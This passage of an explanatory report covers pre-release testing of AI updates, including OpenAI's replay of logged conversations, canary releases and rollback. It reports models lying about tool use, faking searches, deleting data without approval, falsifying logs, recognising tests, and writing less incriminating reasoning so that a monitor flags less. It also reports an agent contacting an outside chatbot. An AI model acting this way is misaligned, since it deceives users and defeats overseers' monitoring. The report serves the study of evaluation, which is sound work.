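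The estimate is noisy because two-thirds of it comes from the 100 conversations with B. Its standard error is 0.047, compared with 0.015 for 1,000 conversations with the new version itself. If the old version had shown B in only 1% of conversations, each approval of B would have a weight of 60, and the standard error would be 0.16, more than the difference between the two versions. If it had never shown B, the logs would be consistent with any approval rate for B, and the new version's true result could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8.

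*Cross-Validated Off-Policy Evaluation* (2024) describes several remedies for the noise. Clipping limits the weights, which introduces bias. With a limit of 3, the estimate in the first example falls to 0.41, so the better version looks worse than the old one. The direct method trains a model to predict users' reactions. If that model predicts 0.5 for A and 0.6 for B, the estimate is 0.56. A doubly robust estimate adds the weighted average of the model's errors on the logged replies. Here that average is 0.06, which brings the estimate back to 0.62. The doubly robust estimate is unbiased if either the reaction model or the weights are correct. But if the old version never showed B, there are no errors on B to average, and the estimate for B depends entirely on the model's prediction.

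A company that frequently updates its system has logs from many versions, but using them all can make the estimate worse. *Effective Evaluation Using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers* (Agarwal, Basu and colleagues, 2017) shows that discarding data sometimes reduces the variance. In the example, adding 1,000 conversations from a version that showed B 1% of the time raises the standard error from 0.047 to 0.082. The paper also proposes two estimators that combine such logs more accurately.

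Reweighting suits systems that choose from a short list, such as recommenders. A language model composes its replies, and two versions rarely write the same one. If a logged reply has 200 tokens and the new version gives each token a probability 5% higher than the old version did, the reply's weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. If each probability is 5% lower, the weight is about 0.00004. The few replies with the largest weights would therefore determine the estimate.

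### How Deployment Simulation works

OpenAI avoids these weights by having the new model write its own replies. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method with five steps:

1. They pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to and including that message and discard the rest.
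2. The candidate model writes the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has seen before.
4. A language model with fixed instructions, called a grader, labels the replies for each known kind of misbehavior. The share it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader labels the new model's real replies, and the researchers compare the two rates.

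A grader has to replace the user's reaction, because the logs contain reactions only to the old replies. Using a grader prevents replies from getting credit merely for pleasing the user, as they did in the A/B test that favored the faulty GPT-4o update. But the researchers did not include sycophancy among the 20 behaviors they tracked. The closest are reinforcing a user's delusions and encouraging emotional dependence.

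The researchers analyzed about 1.3 million conversations with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. All came from ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They left out ChatGPT Enterprise, coding sessions and conversations with attached files, so the results describe only part of OpenAI's traffic.

The same grader produces both the forecast and the outcome, so an accurate forecast doesn't show that the grader is right. A grader that misses half of all fabricated facts will miss about half both before and after release, and the two rates will still agree.

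### Forecasts that changed after registration

The researchers preregistered their GPT-5.4 forecasts, publicly filing the numbers and the scoring rule in advance. They planned to compare the forecasts with two baselines. One assumed that each behavior would be as common as it was with GPT-5.2. The other used Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's existing test set of real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. That set covered only nine categories of disallowed content, such as hate and self-harm.

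If a forecast gives a behavior the probability *p*, and the grader later finds it in *K* of *N* replies, the forecast's score is

−[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] / *N*.

Lower is better. The score is a measure of how surprising the outcome was under the forecast.

The researchers first registered their forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until April 21. They then found two errors in the baselines. One had made the estimates from Challenging Prompts less accurate. The other was a mistyped GPT-5.2 rate for fabricated facts, 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7, which had made the simulation look better than the unchanged-rates baseline.

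| Forecasts | Better than assuming unchanged rates | Better than Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | 11 of 20 (*p* = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (*p* = 0.13) |
| April 20, after release, outcomes unseen | 12 of 20 (*p* = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (*p* = 0.006) |
| Final, with corrected baselines | 11 of 20 (*p* = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (*p* = 0.047) |

The *p* values come from a test of the average difference in score. The only forecasts the team made before release did not significantly beat either baseline. Williams and colleagues report this history themselves and say the final result against Challenging Prompts is not confirmatory. OpenAI's announcement, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts preregistered and doesn't mention the amendment.

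### Which way a rate will move

Deployment Simulation did best at predicting whether a behavior would become more or less common. Between consecutive models, 13 rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right for 12 of them, and Challenging Prompts did for 7. Of all 27 changes, including the smaller ones, the simulation got 20 right and Challenging Prompts got 16.

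The simulation's score of 12 out of 13 is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers made nine of the forecasts retrospectively, all except the four for GPT-5.4. Three of the 13, including one for GPT-5.4, concern extremism. Challenging Prompts found no extremism violations by any model, so it predicted no change and was marked wrong on all three. The simulation got all three right, but each time the simulated rates differed by only about one reply in 200,000, so this could easily be luck. Without extremism, the simulation scores 9 out of 10 and Challenging Prompts 7 out of 10.

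### How accurate the rates were

OpenAI reported that the forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. A behavior with a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically get a forecast of about 15 or 7. Across 60 forecasts for three models, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

A high correlation is easy to achieve here, because some behaviors are a hundred times as common as others with every model. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for simply reusing GPT-5.2's rates. Individual categories are more informative. These are some of the best and worst forecasts, per 100,000 replies:

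| Behavior | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method worked well for lying about tools (first row), which became three times as common. The forecast was within 5% of the new rate. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. That forecast was too low by a factor of 21. OpenAI would have expected the problem to almost disappear, but it became three times as common.

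Calculator hacking is also the method's main success in finding new problems. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an audit of simulated replies would have revealed it before that model's release. They call this limited evidence because it concerns only one fairly common behavior.

Overall, the simulation was no better than assuming unchanged rates. Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But a forecast of no change is bound to do badly in categories selected because they changed. The simulation had the smaller error in only three of the other nine, and a developer doesn't know before release which group a category will fall into.

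### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the replay differs from the real product or because users' conversations have changed. To separate these causes, the researchers also used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations. Differences between that replay and GPT-5.4's real replies come from the replay environment, while differences between that replay and the replay of GPT-5.2's conversations come from the change in conversations.

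Suppose GPT-5.4 shows a behavior 40 times per 100,000 replies in use, 10 times when it replays its own conversations, and 8 times when it replays GPT-5.2's. The environment makes the forecast too low by a factor of 4, and the older conversations lower it by another factor of 1.25, for a total error of a factor of 5. The two errors can also partly cancel. If replaying GPT-5.2's conversations had given 20, the forecast would have been too low by only a factor of 2.

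In the actual forecasts, the largest errors came mainly from the environment. A perfect environment would have reduced the worst error to about a factor of 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was generating replies with different software from the live product's, and they have since corrected this.

This is encouraging, because a developer can improve software more easily than it can predict users. It also suggests people didn't much change how they used ChatGPT between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, at least in ways that affected these behaviors. But the researchers measured outcomes only from 7 to 21 days after release, so they would have missed slower changes in users' habits.

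If the environment distorts two models' rates by the same factor, taking the ratio of their simulated rates cancels the distortion. For harassment, the simulated rates were 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, while the real rates were 56.0 and 63.4. Multiplying GPT-5.2's real rate by the ratio of GPT-5.4's simulated rate to GPT-5.2's gives a forecast of 54.4 for GPT-5.4, which is much closer to the real 63.4 than the simulated 36.5 is. But for sexual content, the same correction would have made the forecast slightly worse.

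The researchers also compared how much rates changed from week to week under a single model with how much they changed from one model to the next. For the typical category, the rate varied more within a deployment than between adjacent ones. New releases made the bigger difference only in the categories that varied most. A rate measured in one week therefore describes a model poorly, even if nobody updates the model.

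Shifts in what people ask probably explain part of this variation, but OpenAI also changed system prompts during the deployments. Chance contributes too. The 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations cover about seven weeks, or roughly 27,000 a week, so a behavior that occurs in 5 of every 100,000 conversations would appear only once or twice in a typical week. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying only the most recent conversations, which should reduce errors from changes in use but leaves fewer examples of rare behaviors.

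### Replaying the work of coding agents

Sessions with coding agents are harder to replay because the agents also read files, run commands and contact other services. The files may have changed since the original session, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model produce the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A third model saw a real and a simulated continuation of each session and had to pick the real one. With a basic tool simulator, the third model mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 11.6% of the time. The researchers gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. This raised the error rate to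 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) used such a replay to compare GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5. The replay predicted that Sol would take more actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. OpenAI then saw an increase of similar size when it monitored employees' real use of the model. This is useful confirmation, but the card doesn't give the numbers needed to judge how close the match was.

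In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a replay of 54,218 internal tasks. The monitor flagged Astra for serious misbehavior 34 times and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times. That difference is too large to be due to chance, but the monitor relies partly on the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. The card also reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in that reasoning. Some of the drop in flags may therefore be due to misbehavior that the monitor no longer detects.

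### Whether a model can tell that it is being tested

A model that recognizes a test may behave better during the test than in deployment. The ability to recognize tests is called evaluation awareness, and it can make a safety test misleading even when the test covers the right topics.

Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work as real use or evaluation. It labeled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations, compared with 98.9% to 100% of records from traditional evaluations, which often have obvious features such as exam-style questions. The real conversations it mislabeled often involved users trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

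The comparison is weak, though, because its traditional tests include mathematics competitions and standard coding benchmarks. OpenAI says that many of its other tests use real conversations and don't have this problem. The experiment shows that replay avoids the problem, but not that it does so better than Challenging Prompts.

The researchers also looked for metagaming, which means reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model. It appeared in 0.12% of real conversations, 0.08% of replayed ones and 0.8% to 76% of cases in the traditional tests. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) tracked such reasoning in an earlier model, o3, during training meant to improve its abilities. The share of alignment tests in which o3 wrote that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%.

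These measures cover only what a model writes down. In one test, where a model could falsify a log, further training cut metagaming from 54.9% to 2.7% of cases and misbehavior from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers could not tell whether the model now behaved better for good reasons or had stopped writing down its metagaming.

Models may also be getting better at recognizing replay, at least in coding. OpenAI found signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of Astra's replayed tasks and 2.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, compared with 0.76% of the original sessions. Several models produced the original sessions, so part of the gap may come from differences between models. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed these signs, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags. Awareness that the models wrote down therefore doesn't explain the improvement, though they may have recognized replays without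 writing it down, and that could explain it.

### Forecasts that OpenAI could not check

The final step requires the measuring procedure to stay the same until after release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) included replay forecasts in April but described them as experimental and sometimes significantly biased. According to the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI had changed the procedure so much by July that it could not fairly compare those forecasts with GPT-5.5's real rates.

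The harassment forecasts show how much the procedure matters. OpenAI predicted 56 violations per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.5 in the April card and 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol in the July card. But when it replayed both models with the new procedure for the July card, it found no significant difference in harassment between them. Most of the apparent improvement therefore probably came from the change in procedure. OpenAI could have avoided this by keeping a copy of the old procedure and running it again on GPT-5.5's conversations.

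The July card also estimates the error from the new environment by replaying GPT-5.5's own conversations. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behavior, such as lying about completed work. These figures leave out errors from changes in users' conversations, so they don't measure the accuracy of the forecasts. OpenAI says it will prioritize validating its forecasts in future cards.

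### Public conversations for outside testers

Only OpenAI can replay its private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tested whether outsiders could make similar forecasts by replaying 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection from 2023 and 2024 that over-represents expert users. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would misbehave less, compared with 50% for guessing.

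Some errors were far larger than these averages. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, studied five OpenAI models and found that 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11. The errors were much larger for six behaviors involving tools and longer tasks, such as lying about tools. WildChat contains little of that kind of work. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting.

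Outside testers usually can't see a model's private reasoning. In Williams and colleagues' study, hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviors from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant. Sheahan and Carroll found a much larger loss of accuracy for concealed uncertainty, where the grader needs to know what the model was unsure about.

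Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies. Eleven of those models also appeared in a ranking from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing dangerous behavior in invented scenarios, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order. This might mean that ordinary conversations provide some evidence about dangerous behavior. But Sheahan and Carroll note that Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect common faults, such as made-up facts, in which case the agreement would be weak evidence about rare dangers. The judge was an OpenAI model and may have favored OpenAI's other models.

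### What a single replayed reply leaves out

In the terms of performative prediction, a replay tests the new model on the distribution that the old model produced. It leaves out how users change in response to the new model, and that change accounted for about half of the improvement among the people making images in Jahani's study.

Replay also leaves out the user's next message. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns and found no meaningful improvement in their forecasts. Extra turns may not matter for most behaviors, but some behaviors take time to develop. Emotional reliance became two and a half times as common with GPT-5.4, although the forecast predicted a slight fall. A replayed conversation also contains the old model's earlier replies, so it can't show where the new model would have led the user from the start. The published results don't show whether this caused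 the error in the emotional reliance forecast.

A replay of logged conversations doesn't include users' replies to the candidate model's new responses. A developer that retrains on users' reactions will use those replies as training data in the next round. A replay can show that a candidate flatters users more often than the current version, but not whether users will reward the flattery or stop asking for criticism. Some faults are also easiest to find in users' reactions. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) uses reasoning models to search those reactions for unknown misbehavior, which is possible only after release.

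Frequent updates also make a forecast harder to check. OpenAI compared its GPT-5.4 forecasts with two weeks of use, during which a product like Cursor's Composer could go through more than 60 checkpoints. Its developer could replay the same conversations with each checkpoint, but would have too little time to confirm a forecast for a rare behavior before the next update. OpenAI's results come from releases that were weeks or months apart, so they are not evidence about continuous learning.

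Replay is much better than a small test at finding harm to a minority. In the earlier example, a test on 1,000 people could not detect a rise in harmful advice from 1.5% to 1.8%. If replay used 200,000 conversations per version, the standard error of the difference would be 0.04 percentage points, so the increase would be obvious if the grader recognized the advice as harmful.

OpenAI says its experiments can't measure behaviors that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Finding an unknown behavior is even harder. When Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations and found no new behaviors, they could rule out only those more common than about one in 35,000, and only by assuming the audit catches every behavior that appears at least ten times. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays,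 but a service with 100 million conversations a day would produce it about ten times daily.

Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations in which serious failures are likely and then correcting for the uneven sample. Off-policy evaluation uses the same kind of reweighting and has the same limit. If a new model can do something that no earlier model could, the old logs may contain no conversation in which a failure involving that ability could occur.

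## Tests that each update must pass before users receive it

Replaying logged conversations shows how a new version would answer old requests, but not how it will work in the live product. Software companies therefore introduce updates to real use gradually. They run a fixed set of tests, run the update silently beside the current version, release it to a small share of users, monitor it once everyone has it, and restore an earlier checkpoint if something goes wrong. The later steps can reveal more kinds of fault but are riskier than the first two.

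### Regression tests

A regression suite is a fixed set of tests for things that earlier versions got right. It takes minutes or hours to run and is good at catching updates that break something outright. It can't catch a fault that nobody wrote a test for, such as the sycophancy in OpenAI's April 2025 update.

A test suite can also miss a slow decline if the company compares each update only with the previous version. Suppose a suite has 1,000 prompts, the current model passes 90%, and the company blocks any update that scores more than 2 points below the previous version. A much tighter limit would block many sound updates, since chance alone can move the score by a point. If every update makes the model 0.1 points worse, nearly all get through, and after 120 updates the pass rate is 78%. A company that compared each update with one fixed older version would notice the decline after about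 20 updates.

### Silent running

In silent or shadow running, the new version receives live inputs but nobody sees or acts on its outputs. Corbin, Maclay and colleagues (2023), in *DEPLOYR*, tried this at Stanford Health Care with 12 models that predict whether a blood test result will be abnormal. They developed the models on test orders from 2015 to 2021. From January 11 to February 15, 2023, signing an order for one of these tests triggered a prediction, which the researchers later compared with the result.

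All 12 models had a lower AUROC in the silent trial than on the old records, and the average fell from 0.79 to 0.74. The drop was 0.01 for the calcium model and 0.08 for the sodium model. The potassium model's AUROC in the silent trial was 0.60, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Corbin and colleagues suggest three possible reasons. The data may have drifted since 2021, some information in the research database may not have been available when the clinician placed the order, and the software that converted live records into the models' inputs was imperfect. A larger test on old records would have missed the last two problems, because they arise only in the live system. The trial didn't measure how much each contributed. Cloud computing for the trial cost less than $300, but a hospital also needs engineers and data scientists to run such a trial.

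A silent run can reveal missing inputs on the first day. Measuring accuracy requires waiting for the outcomes, so a model that predicts readmission within 30 days needs a silent run of at least a month.

The main limit of a silent run is that people can't respond to outputs they don't see. The Stanford models were meant to discourage needless tests. Once clinicians began skipping the tests with the most predictable results, the records would lack the cases the models get right most easily, and measured accuracy would fall. Feedback still affects a silent run of an update, because clinicians are acting on the old version, as Scottish doctors were while researchers developed the fourth version of SPARRA.

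In a silent test, users don't see the chat assistant's replies, so they can't react to them. An agent can be tested this way only with simulated tools, as in OpenAI's replays of coding sessions.

### Release to a small share of users

The next step is a canary release, in which the company gives the new version to only some users. It is the first step that shows how users react, and it limits any harm to the people who have the new version. If the company chooses those people at random, the release is also an A/B test.

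A canary release reveals crashes within minutes, but small changes take longer to detect. In the earlier example, harmful advice rises from 1.5% to 1.8% of conversations. With everyone else as the comparison group, the company needs about 14,000 graded conversations with the new version for an 80% chance of detecting the rise. If its service has a million conversations a day and 1% of users have the update, collecting 14,000 takes almost a day and a half. A company that ships four updates a day would have five newer ones waiting by then. To get the answer within six hours, it would have to expose almost 6% of users to the update.

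No canary release of a few hours can detect a fault that takes weeks to develop, such as emotional reliance.

### Monitoring after release

Monitoring covers every user, so it can find faults too rare to show up in a canary release. But often nobody yet knows which outputs were wrong. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of fraud, which may be discovered only after an investigation or a disputed payment, and loan defaults, which may take months. Engineers therefore watch for changes in the inputs, but these correlate only weakly with losses in performance.

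The same change in the data can have different causes. In Leest and colleagues' main example, a model predicts which customers of a music-streaming service will cancel, and recorded listening suddenly drops. Customers may be listening less, in which case more of them will cancel, or a software fault may have replaced some listening counts with zero while their behavior stayed the same.

The researchers simulated real changes in behavior and data faults, then estimated the model's F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 1. When behavior had changed, reweighting old cases (the correction for covariate shift) gave an estimate that was off by 0.01. When a fault had erased half the counts, reweighting was off by 0.16, compared with 0.09 for assuming that nothing had changed. A second method, which assumes a data fault, was off by 0.05 when there was a fault and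 by 0.41 when behavior had changed. When both causes were present, both methods did worse than assuming no change.

Leest and colleagues propose recording data pipeline faults separately and reproducing both kinds of change on old cases with known outcomes. This generally gave better estimates, though only for faults they had introduced themselves. An assistant's developer faces a similar ambiguity, since complaints could fall because answers improved or because the feedback button broke.

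### Rollback

OpenAI took about a day to roll back GPT-4o. But Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, points out that restoring a configuration can't reverse what an agent has already done in the outside world, such as sending an email.

Rollback also doesn't undo what the system has learned from the faulty version. Ratings of flattering answers may already be in the next training batch, and an agent may have saved a bad rule in its notes and built other rules on it. Chen, Feng and colleagues surveyed research on agents that update their own memories, skills or weights in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026). Most of the work they reviewed concerns keeping bad content out or blocking its immediate effects. They found little evidence on repairing everything derived from bad content, or on whether the problem returns once the agent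 resumes learning. Developers who roll back an update should therefore also remove data from the faulty period and repeat the tests after further rounds of training.

### The odds when updates are frequent

Suppose 5% of updates have a fault that pre-release tests don't detect. A company that ships one update a month releases a faulty one about every 20 months. A company that ships four a day, slightly fewer than Cursor's five-hour cycle allows, ships 120 a month, of which six are faulty on average. The chance that none of the 120 is faulty is 0.95¹²⁰, or 0.2%.

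How much this matters depends on how long the faults last. If each one remains for two days, users have at least one fault about a third of the time. If the company finds and removes each one within five hours, that falls to 4% of the time. Faults that nobody notices accumulate. Small, frequent updates probably carry fewer faults each than large ones, so 5% may be too pessimistic for a company that ships often. But for a 95% chance of a month without faults, the fault rate per update would have to be about 0.04%.

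A clean record can't easily establish such a low rate. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, because

(1 − 3/*n*)ⁿ ≈ *e*⁻³ ≈ 0.05.

After a month of 120 updates without a known fault, the true fault rate could still be 2.5%, which would mean three faults in the next month. To show that the rate is below 0.04%, the company would need about 7,000 faultless updates in a row, which would take almost five years. These figures assume that someone would have noticed every fault and that the updates are independent, although each one builds on the last.

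If an update's canary release produces no serious failure in 14,000 conversations, the true failure rate could still be one in 4,700. At a million conversations a day, that would be more than 200 serious failures daily.

### How a test set wears out

Testing many updates on the same questions creates another problem. Suppose a company has 120 candidate versions, each of which would answer 80% of all similar questions correctly, and tests them on the same 1,000 questions. Chance gives the scores a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, so the best of the 120 will score around 83%. The company will record an improvement of 3 points that doesn't exist, and on new questions its chosen version will score about 80% again. (The effect is smaller if the candidates make many of the same mistakes, as successive updates probably do.)

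A test also becomes less informative when developers read the failures and adjust the training to fix them. This raises the score but may not improve performance on other questions.

Lonkar proposes separating development data, which developers can use as often as they like, from an audit sample that they draw only after freezing the update. If they then change the update because of the audit result, they need to test the changed version on a new sample. A company with many users has plenty of new questions, but judging the answers is expensive. It should also run an older version on the new questions, since a higher score might otherwise only mean that those questions are easier.

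### Checks on agents that update themselves

*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well checks on updates predict later results. Its agents traded in simulated markets based partly on real trading data. The underlying model stayed fixed, but an agent could revise its saved memories or skills after each of five learning episodes. In one experiment, the agent proposed several new versions of its skills, and an acceptance rule either saved one or kept the current version. The researchers then tested every version on episodes not used in the choice. They compared an open rule with one that required improvement and no regression.

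| | Open rule | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Validation agreed with unseen episodes | 56.9% | 55.8% |
| Accepted updates that helped on unseen episodes | 9.3% | 29.5% |
| Harmful updates accepted | 12.4% | 6.2% |
| Better updates passed over | 0.0% | 16.5% |

Validation results matched the unseen results only slightly more than half the time, and the safeguards didn't improve this. They halved the number of harmful updates mainly by letting through far fewer updates overall.

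When the agents had four candidate updates to choose from instead of one, their performance rose by 0.19 points on episodes similar to those they had learned from but fell by 1.46 points under changed conditions. We would expect this if the acceptance rule was picking updates that happened to suit the validation cases.

Only counting regressions could also mislead a developer. One method, SkillOpt, lost performance on an earlier skill slightly less often than an agent that never updated itself (20.8% against 23.6%). But in the worst tenth of cases, its average loss was 12.7 points, compared with 7.5 for the other agent. A regression suite should therefore record the size of regressions as well as their number.

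The experiment covers trading tasks and only five updates to saved files, so the 56% figure is not an estimate for chat assistants or for retraining a model's weights. It does show that a sensible-looking check can predict very little.

### A rule for accepting updates

Lonkar proposes that an agent should adopt an update permanently only if it meets five conditions:

- The developer freezes the update before drawing the audit sample.
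- It beats the current version on at least one chosen objective by a margin δ that is large enough to matter.
- On every protected capability, it scores no more than ε below a fixed reference version.
- It passes every mandatory check, such as limits on tools, data access and spending. A high score elsewhere can't compensate for a failure here.
- It gets through a limited canary release.

The fixed reference prevents the slow decline described earlier. When the company eventually has to replace the reference, it compares the new one with the old in a "bridge" test. The permitted losses still add up across replacements, so if each one may lose 1 point, five can lose a total of 5 points.

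An update can also change the style of a system's answers so that an automated grader overrates them. Lonkar therefore uses a more trusted procedure, such as a panel of people, to judge a separate sample for each update and correct for the grader's error. This could reveal that a grader rewards flattery, provided the panel doesn't reward it too.

The rule requires a lot of data because its guarantee covers every candidate the agent will ever propose, so the total permitted chance of error must be divided among them. If that total is 5% and candidate number *j* gets a share of 1/(*j*(*j* + 1)), Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound that Lonkar uses, gives the number of fresh test cases required. With a 2-percentage-point allowance for chance error on one measure, the first candidate requires about 18,000 and the 120th about 63,000. Testing four updates a day for a month would take over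 six million cases in total. Less cautious statistical methods would require fewer. Lonkar tested the method only in a statistical simulation, not on a real agent.

### Certified guardrails

A developer can also limit the harm from a bad update by letting the system act only when it appears reliable and refer other cases to a person. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) study how to certify such a guardrail, which means showing with 95% confidence that at most 10% of the cases it lets through are wrong. If the true error rate is 5%, a test with 179 cases that the guardrail lets through has an 80% chance of showing this. Certifying 50 kinds of request separately takes 450 cases for each kind, or 13,407 if the true error rate is 9%, because 9% is hard to distinguish from 10%.

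A certificate covers one version of a system and one mix of cases, and a system that keeps learning changes both. Repeating the 50-part certificate for each of 120 monthly updates would take 2.7 million labeled cases a month, even at the lower figure.

Priye and colleagues also tested an unchanged certificate on a different mix of requests to an assistant. When requests the assistant couldn't handle made up 30% of the total, accuracy on accepted requests fell to 75.3%. Reweighting with the exact new proportions raised it to 93.5%, but the system then acted on only 45.5% of requests.

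Reweighting could not help with concept shift, where the right answers change. With a 5% shift, fresh labels restored precision to 91.3%, but the system acted on only about half as many requests as before. With a 10% shift, the system acted on no requests after recalibration. Monitoring was too slow to protect users in the meantime, detecting a 2.5% shift within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time.

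### An assurance case for a process of updating

An assurance case that describes one checkpoint is out of date as soon as the next checkpoint replaces it. Hodge and colleagues write that developers of safety-critical autonomous systems must maintain the case throughout a system's life. The case must include evidence that the system will continue to operate safely, and the developer needs a plan for responding when monitoring shows that an assumption no longer holds.

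For an updating learner, the central claim could be that every version released by a given process is acceptably safe while certain conditions hold. This resembles the change plans that regulators of medical software can approve in advance. For the email assistant described at the start, the conditions might be:

| Part of the case | Example |
|---|---|
| Limits on permitted change | Updates may alter wording and tone. A new ability, such as sending emails without approval, needs a new case. |
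| Protected behaviors | On fresh complaint letters, the assistant points out a forgotten request at least as often as version 1 did, within 2 points. |
| Triggers for re-testing | The share of long letters changes by 5 points, or the company has released 50 updates since the last full test. |
| Conditions for rollback | Independent graders find empty praise in more than 5% of sampled replies. The company restores the last fully tested version and discards ratings collected since. |

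The company would need evidence that its checks work. It could plant faults in trial updates and count how many the checks catch. If they catch all of 60 planted faults, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of about 5% on the miss rate for faults of that kind. If a tenth of real updates are faulty, at most about 0.5% of all updates would carry a fault past the checks. This test takes far less time than waiting for 7,000 faultless updates, but it doesn't measure how well the checks catch kinds of fault that nobody thought to plant.

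### What developers report using

Some developers already use parts of this approach. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to a news summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. The tests before internal use include replaying records of employees' coding work. Employees then use the model in their real work, which serves as a small first release, although employees are not typical users. Outside testers examine the most capable models before public release, and OpenAI reviews the warnings that monitoring produced during internal use.

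Developers need to be able to stop a problem quickly as well as detect it quickly. 日本時事新聞 describes an incident on September 20 in which a research agent sent questions to an outside chatbot through a misconfigured network service. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job stopped only after two and a half hours. OpenAI's central control system can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That figure applies to research jobs, not to rolling back a public model.

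OpenAI has also blocked an update because it was less safe than its predecessor. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model was less lazy, but worse at reporting its actions honestly and at asking permission before going ahead with tasks. When OpenAI promised in 2025 to let behavioral problems block a release, there was no public evidence of this kind that it would.

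METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists timelines for evaluations before deployment, during training and after deployment as a common feature of developers' policies. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI reconsiders its safety reports on its most capable models at least every six months, and must revise them if further training changes a model's capabilities. A model updated four times a day would go through about 730 updates in six months, so the requirement to revise after further training matters more. However, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* concerns catastrophic and systemic risks, so an update that only made a model more flattering might not require a revision.

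OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, but it calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star." Its guidelines are for training runs rather than frequent small product updates.

### The cost of waiting

The main objection to this testing is that it delays fixes for known faults. When OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, users had to wait longer for a less lazy model.

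Delaying an update for more tests sometimes does more harm than releasing it. Suppose a known fault causes a system to give 100 people a day bad advice, and a fix is ready. The fix has a 5% chance of introducing a new fault that would affect 1,000 people a day for ten days, so releasing it now would cause an expected 500 new cases of harm. Another week of tests that catch 80% of such faults would prevent an expected 400 of these cases, but the old fault would cause 700 in the meantime, so the company should release the fix now. If the same tests took three days, the old fault would cause only 300 cases during the delay, and the company should wait.

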